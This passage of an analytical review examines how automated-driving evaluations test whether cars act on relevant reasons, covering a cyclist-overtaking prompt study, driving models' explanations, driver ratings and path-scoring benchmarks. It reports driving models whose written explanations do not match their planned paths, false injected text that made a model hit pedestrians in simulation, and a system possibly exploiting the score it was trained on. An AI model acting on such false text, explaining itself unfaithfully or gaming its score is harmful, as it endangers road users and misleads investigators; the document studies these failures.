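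The finding on following time is weaker than it looks, because all three values tested (12, 18 and 24 seconds) are beyond the 10 seconds at which the study assumes the cyclist becomes uncomfortable. The test can't distinguish a model that ignores the cyclist's discomfort from one that had already taken it into account at 12 seconds. Comparing 5 seconds with 5 minutes would be more informative.

The effect of the passenger's hurry is harder to defend. Under the stricter version of the experts' principles, it would be reasonable for the hurry to have no effect, because the passenger's convenience alone could not justify crossing the line, but being in a hurry is not a reason to wait.

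### Overtaking towards an oncoming car

The researchers chose the prompt partly because it agreed with the experts, so its later agreement with them is not independent evidence. Their standard for agreement is a bigger problem. Before choosing a prompt, they tried the step-by-step and option-comparing versions in three scenes. The table gives the number of overtakes out of 30.

| Scene | Step by step, any length | Comparing options, any length | Step by step, short | Comparing options, short |
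|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty opposite lane | 15 | 23 | 29 | 29 |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 s away | 9 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty lane, car behind | 5 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

With answers of any length, the model given the option-comparing prompt overtook towards the oncoming car 28 times. Suryana and colleagues describe this as strongly aligned with expert judgment and use it as a reason for choosing that prompt. But the experts had considered a road with an empty opposite lane, and those who favoured overtaking did so only if it was safe, so their judgment doesn't extend to a road with an oncoming car.

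Such an overtake isn't necessarily reckless. In a study of real driving that the researchers cite, people overtook cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds to a collision with oncoming traffic, so 8.5 seconds is fairly generous. Still, an oncoming car should count against overtaking, and this prompt produced slightly more overtakes with an oncoming car (28) than without one (23). This small difference could be due to chance, but a responsive model should have overtaken less.

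With short answers, overtakes fell from 29 to none, as expected. This is the study's clearest evidence that the model responded to a safety reason. The researchers also let the model make decisions for a moving car in CARLA, where it overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind when a car was coming. They present this as confirmation of the earlier results, but they used short answers in CARLA. The CARLA results confirm the short-answer behaviour and contradict the 28 overtakes that the researchers had counted as agreement.

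The short-answer version has its own problem, as it seems to respond inconsistently to a car behind. On the empty road, adding a car behind cut the overtakes from 29 to 1, but in the 3,600 later runs it made overtaking more likely. There is no clear reason for the difference. A car behind could make pulling out riskier, since its driver may be pulling out too, but that would apply just as much when another car is approaching.

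The length of the answer also had opposite effects in different scenes. Short answers made overtaking more common on the empty road and eliminated it when a car was oncoming, so the odds ratio of 0.015 applies only to the oncoming-car scene. Answer length is irrelevant to road users, but in that scene shortening the answer cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66, a larger change than the whole range of time-to-collision produced.

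The long answers would also have arrived too late. They took 17 to 20 seconds on average, and a car 8.5 seconds away would have passed by then. Short answers took 4 to 6 seconds. The researchers give conflicting accounts of which length they used in the first comparison, but its 30 overtakes out of 30 are much closer to the short-answer result (29) than to the others (15 and 23).

### What the added reasons did

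The shift from 0 to 30 overtakes is too large to be chance. But the prompt with reasons was longer than the prompt without them, named thirteen considerations, and presented legality as something to weigh against other things. Presenting legality this way may have worked as permission to break the rule. One sentence saying that the car may cross the line when the road is clear might have had the same effect.

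The study can't rule this out, because the researchers always gave all thirteen reasons together and never tried a neutral text of similar length. It also can't show which reason mattered. If the model would still have overtaken without the sentence about the cyclist's comfort, that sentence did not contribute to the decision.

The 3,600 later runs can't show whether the reasons made the model more sensitive to the oncoming car, because all of them included the reasons. The researchers would have had to vary the time-to-collision without the reasons as well. The image also stayed the same throughout these runs, so the results show how the model responded to typed facts, not to what a camera would record.

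Suryana and colleagues describe the result in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they say the method assesses whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but in the discussion they say it "does not claim causal relationships". Since they controlled the prompt and kept the scene the same, the added text did cause the model to overtake, but they have not shown that the meaning of the reasons caused it.

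Thirty runs with the same image and text measure how much the model's answers vary in one situation, but they don't show how it would behave on another road. Even in that situation, a model that never overtakes in 30 runs could still have a true overtaking rate of almost 10%.

### Whether driving models act on what they write

GPT-4.1 is several generations old. Suryana and colleagues left out GPT-5.2 because of cost and access. Their code is public, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the cyclist test on a newer model. The most relevant recent experiments use models built for driving, and most change the model's own explanation instead of the reasons in its prompt.

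In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 50,000 driving examples and trained models on versions with different kinds of information removed. Removing the written reasoning barely affected the quality of the models' plans, but removing the typed information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. A model trained with neither images nor written reasoning planned at least as well as one trained on everything.

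These results show that a model can learn to plan without written reasoning, but not whether a model that does write its reasoning uses it. To test that, researchers need to change a trained model's written reasoning and see whether its planned path changes.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber tested ORION, a driving model trained on CARLA data, and two versions of Alpamayo, a model from the chip company NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first version. Alpamayo writes a short account of what is causing its next manoeuvre, and a second component generates the path from both the images and that text. As a check, the Uber team first removed each model's text and put the same text back, which changed nothing.

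ORION's explanations agreed best with its driving, but their meaning had little effect on how it drove. One explanation that ORION had written while braking shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 m over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m. Replacing the explanation with the repeated word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the text meant. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened its planned path over two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. In a continuous drive, the false report of a car left it 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been after six seconds. Alpamayo-R1's response was three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output, but they note that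 version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

Alpamayo was trained on real roads, and the simulated images differed from its training data. The model may have relied more on the text because it could interpret these images less well, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested Alpamayo on real recordings. A model may react to any change of wording, so they compared each edit with a harmless paraphrase. If $d$ is the average distance between the original path and the path after an edit, the effect of the changed meaning is

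$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Reversing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it. This was about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved the path by 3.28 m. The other changes of meaning had 14% to 18% of the camera effect. Deleting the explanation had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 seems able to do without its explanation, but a wrong one can still misdirect it.

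The researchers also checked whether the models drove in the direction they had stated. Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA, another driving model, did so in 187 of 202, although deleting AutoVLA's explanation affected its path more than reversing the decision stated in it. Alpamayo's low score may partly reflect how direction was measured, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

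In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a conflicting result. When they gave Alpamayo 1.5 explanations that called for incompatible manoeuvres, its path stayed the same. The path also stayed the same when they masked parts of the input, so strong visual evidence doesn't explain the result. However, they ran this test on only one scene. The Uber experiment and the recordings both suggest that explanations have some influence on the path, and they deserve more weight.

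The same benchmark shows why an evaluator can't rely on a model's answers about causes. Across 13 models, the accuracy of answers about what was affecting the car was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-smallest path error on the original scenes, but it answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although unreadable answers counted as wrong.

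Another experiment, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged explanations from both versions in 200 scenes. The later version often planned better paths even where its explanation was no better or was worse. Better driving is therefore not evidence that a model's explanations have become more truthful.

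*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who found that when they disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input, its path shifted 5.3 times as much when its explanation also changed as when it didn't. A changing explanation could therefore be a useful warning sign. But the disturbance could have altered the explanation and the path separately, so the finding doesn't show that one caused the other.

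These tests cover Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which are no longer the newest versions. NVIDIA opened Alpamayo 2 Super to commercial use in August 2026, according to PC Format's *NVIDIA udostępnia Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) discussed fitting such models within a car's limits on computing power and response time. Shorter reasoning would make the models faster, but the CARE-Drive results suggest it could also change what they decide. The version installed in the car therefore needs its own test.

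### A truthful explanation is not the same as a responsive car

The tracking condition applies to the car's behaviour, not to its explanations. A car that gives a cyclist more room when the cyclist wobbles is responding to the right reason, even if its written explanation is nonsense and useless to an investigator. Another car could follow its written reasoning exactly, but if that reasoning mentioned a cyclist who wasn't there, the car would be responding to a reason that didn't exist.

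The Uber team showed that the second case can be dangerous. They kept replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text with a statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. With its own text, it had always stopped. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. A cyclist at the edge of the road is probably more like the pedestrian than the stopped car.

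Editing the text therefore tests the explanation, while editing the scene tests how the car responds to reasons. Manalu and colleagues did both. They erased objects listed as important in the models' explanations from the camera images and ran the models again. The new explanations no longer included those objects, but the new paths didn't always match the new explanations.

Some researchers are trying to build in a connection between a model's explanation and the path it plans. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a model on explanations taken from the internal records of a rule-based planner, including its active constraints and safety checks, instead of explanations written afterwards. This makes the training examples truthful, but the model could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so it would need the same tests.

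### A better test for the cyclist case

A better version of CARE-Drive would start with a list of changes to the scene and the effect each should have on overtaking. Writing this list before running the model prevents an evaluator from justifying whatever happens after the fact.

| Change to the scene | Expected effect on overtaking |
|---|---|
| A broken line replaces the double line | More likely |
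| A car approaches, or a bend hides the road ahead | Less likely |
| The car has followed closely for five minutes instead of five seconds | More likely, if passing is safe |
| The passenger's meeting moves to an hour later | Less likely, or no change |
| The cyclist's jersey is a different colour | No change |

If a camera could see the change, it should appear in the image as well as in the typed description. The last row is a test for responses to things that don't matter.

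Testers would then run each pair of scenes with five versions of the prompt: no added text, a neutral text of the same length, a bare permission to cross the line, one relevant reason, and a paraphrase of that reason. If permission alone produces as many overtakes as the reason, the reason has had no additional effect. If the paraphrase changes the decision, the model's decision depends on the wording.

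The important quantity is how much more the model responds to the situation when it has the reason. Let $p_{R,1}$ and $p_{R,0}$ be the probabilities of overtaking with the reason in the prompt, in a scene where it applies strongly and one where it hardly applies. Let $p_{N,1}$ and $p_{N,0}$ be the same probabilities with the neutral text. Then

$$\text{effect of the reason} = (p_{R,1} - p_{R,0}) - (p_{N,1} - p_{N,0})$$

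Suppose the reason is the cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind. Given this reason, the model overtakes 30% of the time after five seconds behind the cyclist and 80% after five minutes. Given neutral text, it overtakes 30% and 40% of the time. The effect is the difference between these increases, $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$. If the reason merely made the model more likely to overtake regardless of the wait, raising both neutral figures by 40 points to 70% and 80%, the effect would be zero.

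Thirty runs for each of the four probabilities would not be enough. If the probabilities were near 50%, the margin of error on the effect would be about ±0.36, almost as large as the effect. Ten runs on each of forty different roads, for each probability, would reduce the margin to about ±0.10 if the roads gave similar results, and would also show whether they did. That is 1,600 runs per reason, so testing five reasons would take 8,000, a little over twice as many as the main CARE-Drive experiment.

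The evaluator should use a separate set of roads to choose the prompt, and should choose it for the stability of its answers, not for their agreement with the experts. Any expert verdict should be about the exact scene in the test, including oncoming traffic. Answers should be the same length in the test as they will be on the road. An evaluator who tries several lengths should report the results for each one separately, because a single average would have hidden the change from 28 overtakes to none.

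For a model that also writes its own explanation, the evaluator can add the Uber team's reinsertion check and the paraphrased and reversed explanations that Manalu and colleagues used. The car should not be on the road if its path changes with the text but not with the scene. If the path changes correctly with the scene but not with the text, the car may be responding to the right reasons, but an investigator shouldn't rely on its explanations after a crash.

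## Checking the measurements against what people judge

A low reason score for the cyclist implies that cyclists would object to the manoeuvre, which an evaluator can test by asking them. Researchers have compared driving measurements with people's judgements by questioning drivers after simulated drives, interviewing Tesla owners, and having people rate or compare planned paths. The results are mixed, and nearly all the judgements come from people inside the car or looking at it on a screen.

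### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared what 24 drivers did in a driving simulator with how they rated the car afterwards. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, repeatedly entering the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic. Software steered the car along a pre-recorded path. At some point in every automated drive, that path led into a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to notice and steer away.

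Each driver did four drives with each of two kinds of steering. In shared steering, the driver and the software turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the software's force. In traded steering, the software's force drops to zero as soon as the driver pushes harder than a low threshold, and starts to build up again one second after the driver stops pushing.

After each drive, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt safe" from 1 to 10. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the recorded behaviour.

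| Rating | Behaviour expected to predict it | Predictions that held |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time, peak steering force, steering reversals, jerk, time-to-collision | 0 of 5 |
| The car understood me | Steering conflict, number of takeovers | 1 of 2 (steering conflict) |
| I understood the car | Steering conflict, steering reversals | 0 of 2 |
| We worked together | Steering conflict, peak steering force, steering reversals, takeovers | 0 of 4 |
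| I felt responsible | Takeovers, deviation from the reference path | 0 of 2 |

Steering conflict is the product of the driver's and the software's turning forces when they oppose each other. If the driver pushes left with 1 newton-metre and the software pushes right with 2, the conflict is 2. Drivers who experienced more conflict felt less understood (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Among 15 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, but this link remains significant after correction, since multiplying its p-value by 15 gives 0.015.

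Another significant link ran in the wrong direction, with drivers who reacted later to the failure reporting more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). That result would not remain significant after the same correction, so it may be due to chance. George and colleagues consider whether feeling in control made drivers complacent, but doubt it because shared steering produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings of control. However, they calculated the slope with the type of steering held constant. Complacent drivers could react late under both types even if shared steering speeds everyone up, so the comparison does not rule out complacency.

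### What deviation from the path measured

In this experiment, distance from the reference trajectory, which normally indicates how well a controller works, indicated how much the driver had changed the car's course. A driver who did nothing would have had the best trajectory tracking, but the car would have hit the motorcyclist.

George and colleagues expected drivers who moved the car further from the path to feel more responsible for the driving, but they found no such link (slope −0.02, p = 0.77). The p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.17 to 0.13 for the slope, which excludes a strong link but not a weak one. Responsibility ratings were also uniformly high with both kinds of steering, which left little variation for any behavioural measure to predict. The ratings may have been high because the researchers had told everyone to intervene when the car behaved unsafely.

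The finding concerns drivers correcting a faulty path, whereas the simulated car behind the cyclist had a sound path and nobody correcting it. The finding therefore can't be used to argue that people don't care about tracking error.

### Single moments and whole trips

The researchers calculated deviation as a root mean square over the whole drive, which took about 103 seconds. Suppose a driver follows the path exactly except for a 3-second swerve, 2 m wide, around the motorcyclist. The result is

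$$2\sqrt{\frac{3}{103}} \approx 0.34 \text{ m}$$

A driver who stays 34 cm to one side of the path throughout gets the same figure and probably hits the motorcyclist.

The drivers' explanations were mostly about particular moments. One felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early, and others disliked the wheel pushing against them. George and colleagues conclude that future studies should measure behaviour around single events, such as the timing of a manoeuvre or a burst of opposing force. This is plausible, but confirming it would require ratings of individual events, and the drivers in this experiment gave only one set of ratings per drive.

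For the cyclist case, an evaluator could ask for separate ratings of how the car pulls out, passes and returns to the lane. The wait would need one overall rating, because it may contain no single moment worth rating.

In an exploratory analysis directly relevant to the cyclist case, drivers who spent longer in the opposite lane tended to feel safer and trust the car more (slopes of 0.22 and 0.24). More time in that lane lowers the road policymaker's score, so the driver's approval and the policymaker's score would move in opposite directions. The evidence is thin because the analysis compared nine behavioural measures with seven ratings, giving 63 slopes, of which about three would reach significance by chance.

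### A fixed controller that seemed to understand

The car in the simulator followed a recorded path with fixed settings and did not adapt to the driver. Some drivers still reported that it had anticipated their intentions, for example when it began to overtake just when they wanted to. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the steering carefully, without making the car adaptive.

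Passenger satisfaction, however widespread, does not show that a car meets the tracking condition. A car that always overtakes after ten seconds will seem perceptive to a hurried passenger and pushy to a relaxed one, although it has not responded to either passenger's reasons. Testing for tracking requires changing the passenger's reasons and observing whether the car responds.

Suryana's dissertation, which includes the simulator study, concludes that behavioural data can capture aspects of the tracking condition at single events, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer responsibility. The experiment supports the conclusion about responsibility better than the one about tracking. The controller did not respond to anyone's reasons, so low steering conflict can only have meant that the recorded path happened to suit the driver.

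George and colleagues treat the ratings as evidence of how much control drivers felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had.

### What Tesla users reported

Interviews with owners cover far more driving than a simulator can, but they rely on memory. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They left out four in German. The interviewers had recruited participants mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and the interviews averaged 78 minutes.

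Nobody had asked the participants about meaningful human control, so the researchers searched the transcripts for relevant passages. They removed common words, then looked for pairs of words, such as "emergency" and "braking" or their near-synonyms, within 20 words of each other. They judged whether each passage described a safety feature working as Tesla says it should, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the feature. The table gives some of the situations they found.

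| Situation | Worked as Tesla describes | Driver felt safe or trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The car shows a vehicle in the blind spot | Yes | Yes |
| The car keeps its lane on a long motorway trip | Yes | Yes |
| The car keeps its lane but passes too close to parked vehicles | Yes | No |
| The car warns of a possible collision that is still far off | Yes | No |
| The car brakes when nothing is there | No | No |

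Lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring satisfied both tests in more than 80% of the passages about them, while emergency braking and collision warnings did so less consistently. In the researchers' full summary of 14 situations, the car met both Tesla's specification and the driver's expectation in five, only the specification in three, and neither in six.

The three split cases are the most useful for an evaluator. Keeping to the lane beside a row of parked cars satisfies the specification and would give a very small tracking error, but one driver found it "very unsafe" and stressful. A car that passes a cyclist exactly as planned but far too close fails in much the same way.

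The coding involved judgement, and the paper reports no check by a second coder. In one case, a car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight through it. The paper classes this as a malfunction, which seems doubtful because it also describes the lane-keeping feature as working as intended, only in the wrong lane. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, since Tesla gave early access to the Beta software partly based on drivers' safety scores.

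An earlier analysis of the same interviews separates feelings from reasons more clearly. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked at passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane. For each one they recorded whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want, and whether the driver felt safe. Adding up their figures for the four tasks gives these totals:

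| | Car followed the driver's reason | Car did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Driver felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |

In every passage where a driver felt unsafe, the driver described a car that had not followed their reason. Feeling safe was less informative, since drivers also felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages where the car had not followed their reason.

Their explanations vary. One driver felt safe because they had a foot resting on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. That driver was confident in their own ability to correct the car, so an evaluator who counted the answer as approval of the braking would have misread it.

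Another driver described the car moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers classed this as a reason not followed. But the driver presumably wanted to get somewhere quickly, and the car served that goal better than the driver's own choice would have. The lane change failed an immediate expectation but satisfied a more distant reason, so a single yes or no can't describe it. Some of the 13 exceptions may be like this, which would make the gap between feelings and reasons smaller than it appears in the table.

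### Waymo's rated paths

Asking people to rate planned paths avoids the problem of memory and lets a developer score a new system without recruiting new participants. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, built such a measure at Waymo from 4,021 recordings of rare situations, including cyclists losing control and debris on the road. For each recording, trained raters picked three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10.

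Each path starts with 10 points. The raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. They can deduct more when several problems occur together.

The rater feedback score then measures how close a system's plan comes to a well-rated path. The comparison takes place three and five seconds into the plan. If rated path $i$ has $r_i$ points, and the plan is $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ metres away from it lengthwise and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ metres sideways, then the plan's score at that moment is

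$$s = \max_i \; r_i \times 0.1^{\max(e_i - 1,\, 0)}, \qquad e_i = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

where the two $\tau$ values are tolerances. A plan within the tolerances gets the full points of the rated path, and beyond them the score falls steeply. The final score is the average of the two moments, or 4 if the average is lower.

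In the cyclist case, the rating scheme scores waiting higher than a safe overtake across the double line. The overtake loses 2 points for legality and gets 8, while waiting loses at most 1 point for efficiency and gets 9 or 10. As with the NAVSIM scores, the deduction does not grow as the wait gets longer.

The tolerances cause more trouble. At higher speeds they are 1.0 m sideways after three seconds and 1.8 m after five. They shrink at low speed, and for a car starting at 5 m/s the five-second tolerance is 1.24 m. Suppose the raters gave 8 points to an overtake that is alongside the cyclist after five seconds, with 1.5 m to spare. A plan that matches it after three seconds but ends up 1.2 m closer leaves only 30 cm, and also gets 8 points. A plan that ends up 1.5 m closer touches the cyclist. Its score is at least

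$$\frac{8 + 8 \times 0.1^{0.21}}{2} \approx 6.5$$

which is above the 6 points that the raters require of a path they consider safe and feasible. The score is a reasonable test of whether a system chose a sensible manoeuvre. It is a poor test of how much room the car left.

Xu and colleagues compared the score with average displacement error across 19 systems and found only a mild relationship. WayNet had one of the smallest displacement errors but a much lower score than most systems, while HMVLM had a mediocre error and one of the best scores. This is good evidence that the two measures differ, but it doesn't by itself show which is closer to what people think.

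To support their measure, Xu and colleagues made three changes that they expected to improve a basic system: training on rare scenes, adding cameras, and sampling several plans. The score rose with each change, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. A more direct test would be to ask raters to judge the systems' plans, to see whether a plan near a well-rated path also gets a good rating.

Poutine, the leading system in their comparison, scored 7.986, but its developers had used the rater feedback score as the training reward. That makes its high score weaker evidence of good driving, because training may have taught it to exploit the tolerances as well as to drive sensibly. The benchmark is still in use, and progress on it seems slow. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists SimWAM, at 7.84, and FROST-Drive, at 7.856, among the ten best published results.

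### Learning which path people prefer

People often find it easier to choose between two paths than to score either one. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to make such choices. It uses 5,730 pairs of paths from NAVSIM scenes. In each pair, one path is the human driver's and the other comes from a large set of ready-made paths.

They chose pairs that were hard for the extended NAVSIM score. In some pairs, one path strayed from its lane but made good progress, while the other kept to the lane and made less. The other pairs differed only in progress. The model received camera images, an overhead map with both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the lane-keeping and progress subscores.

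On the 1,166 test pairs, each method agreed with the human preference this often:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Extended NAVSIM score | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% |
| Conventional classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the path the human drove | 78.2% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the published counts, in which the human path was preferred in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. DriveCritic had no label showing which path was human, so it could not have applied this rule directly. But it could have learned to recognise human-looking driving, which would be hard to distinguish from good judgement in this test.

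The NAVSIM score's low figure is partly due to how the test scenes were selected. When two paths differ only in progress, the score always ranks the faster one higher, and the test contains many scenes where the annotator preferred the slower one. The result shows that the score handles these situations badly, but it is weak evidence of how the score performs in ordinary driving.

The "human preference" in the test is also the preference of one person. The paper's main author, who had researched automated driving for over five years, labelled every test pair and discarded those too ambiguous to judge. For training, Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in the lane-keeping pairs and had GPT-5 label the others. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether other people would agree. DriveCritic's verdicts were also inconsistent fairly often. When Song and colleagues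 swapped the order of the two paths, the verdict stayed the same in 81.8% of pairs.

### Deciding when a rule applies

A newer system from an overlapping group at NVIDIA uses a model to decide which rules matter and leaves the measuring to ordinary code. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, start from the subscores of the extended NAVSIM score. For each scene, the model gives every rule a relevance $g_m$ between 0 and 1, and the total is

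$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the subscore and $w_m$ its usual weight. If the car crosses a line to get round an obstacle, the model can set the relevance of the lane rule to zero, and the crossing costs nothing. In the NAVSIM benchmark, the waiver for rule-breaking depends on what one recorded driver did. Here it depends on the model's reading of the scene.

Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second clips from drives in which a human driver had scored badly on at least some rules. Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances and found fault with 15.3% of the clips. The dataset is valuable because it contains many cases in which people approve of driving that the rules penalise.

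The researchers used 1,083 test clips to measure how often each evaluator scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. DriveJudge did so 78.9% of the time and the extended NAVSIM score 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With the best of the three cut-offs they report, DriveJudge classified 84.0% of clips correctly. An evaluator that approved every clip would have been right 76.7% of the time, because that share of the clips was reasonable.

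DriveJudge also beat DriveCritic by 6.5 percentage points at choosing between paths. The researchers ran this comparison on 862 of DriveCritic's test pairs, after removing more of the ambiguous ones, so neither system's result can be compared with the 76.0% above.

The formula can give a high score to a car that hits something, because a collision is only one term in an average. With seven equally weighted rules, all of them relevant, a car that hit something and did everything else perfectly would score 0.86. The weight on collisions would have to be very large to prevent this. The NAVSIM score avoids the problem by setting the whole score to zero for an at-fault collision.

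There is a deeper problem with the training labels. When annotators called a clip reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, Sun and colleagues trained the model to treat the rule as not applying. This works well for a driver who edges over a line to get round a stopped van. But if annotators tend to overlook close passes, the model will learn that clearance doesn't matter near cyclists.

### Whose approval

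Drivers rated the simulated car, Tesla owners described their own cars, and trained raters or annotators judged the paths on a screen. None of these studies asked cyclists or oncoming drivers to judge an overtaking manoeuvre from their own position on the road. This matters because the overtaking experiments by Rasch and colleagues showed that drivers and cyclists can worry about different things.

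Pooling the groups would hide the disagreement between them. Suppose 90 of 100 passengers approve of an overtake and 30 of 100 cyclists do. The pooled approval is 60%, which describes neither group. With 300 passengers and 100 cyclists, it would be 75%, even with the same approval rate within each group. Reporting the groups separately keeps the result from depending on how many people were recruited from each.

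Bystanders are another group, and their judgements are hard to weigh. A pedestrian who watches the car cross a double line has no stake in the passenger's meeting and may see the road better than either party, but may know nothing about the six minutes before the pass.

### When approval is a poor guide

People can approve of an unjustified manoeuvre or object to a justified one. A passenger who sees an empty lane may be pleased with an overtake just before a bend, even if the lane was empty only by luck. One Tesla owner was grateful for an emergency stop in front of a car they hadn't seen, but a passenger who never learned the reason for the stop might have reported it as a fault.

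This doesn't make ratings worthless. Their value depends on which reason the evaluator wants to check.

| Reason | What ratings can establish | What the evaluator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist's comfort | How comfortable cyclists felt, directly | Enough cyclists, of different ages and experience |
| The cyclist's safety | How risky the pass felt | Clearance, speed, and records of crashes and near misses |
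| The passenger's time | How frustrating the delay was | The length of the delay and its consequences |
| Obeying the road marking | Whether people tolerate the violation | The wording of the rule and the car's position |
| Preventing a head-on collision | Very little | How far the car could see, and the speed of oncoming traffic |

A cyclist who felt frightened was frightened, and no calculation can correct them. But a thousand satisfied passengers can't make the road ahead visible.

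No instrument measures justification, so it may have to come from human judgement in the end, and an evaluator who looks beyond people's ratings risks only substituting their own opinion. But people who know how far the car could see, how long it had waited and how the cyclist felt are better placed to judge the overtake than people who have watched four seconds of video. An evaluator can give raters those facts and see whether they change their minds. Their approval is poor support for the overtake if they withdraw it when they learn about the bend, and better support, though not proof, if they don't.

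### A validation procedure

George and colleagues end their study with steps for designing experiments on drivers. An evaluator could extend these steps as follows to check a reason score for the cyclist case.

1. Write down whose reason the score represents and what it predicts. For example, a pass with 1.0 m of clearance should get worse ratings from cyclists than a pass with 1.5 m at the same speed. Do this before collecting any data.
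2. Choose the scenes. Vary the clearance, the length of the wait, the road marking and the view ahead, one at a time. Include ordinary drives as well as the hard cases, because a test made up only of scenes that defeat one measure will flatter its rivals.
3. Recruit passengers, cyclists and oncoming drivers, and show each group the event from its own position. Ask for a rating straight after each event, and another for the whole encounter.
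4. Ask how the manoeuvre felt and whether it was justified as two separate questions. Then reveal the relevant facts, such as a hidden bend, and ask the second question again.
5. Measure how well people within each group agree with each other. If two cyclists agree on only 70% of pairs, a score that agrees with cyclists on 70% is doing about as well as another cyclist would.
6. Compare the score with simple rivals, such as clearance alone, a timer, or always preferring the human driver's path. A complicated score that can't beat them has not earned its complexity.
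7. Use enough independent scenes and people. An agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 independent comparisons, and 4 points with 400. Ten ratings from one cyclist don't count as ten cyclists.
8. Examine the disagreements one by one. Where a cyclist was uncomfortable and the cyclist's comfort score was high, correct the score. Where passengers approved and the car could not see far enough, leave the safety score alone.
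9. Repeat the test with new people on new roads, using scenes that no developer has trained on, and again whenever the driving software changes.
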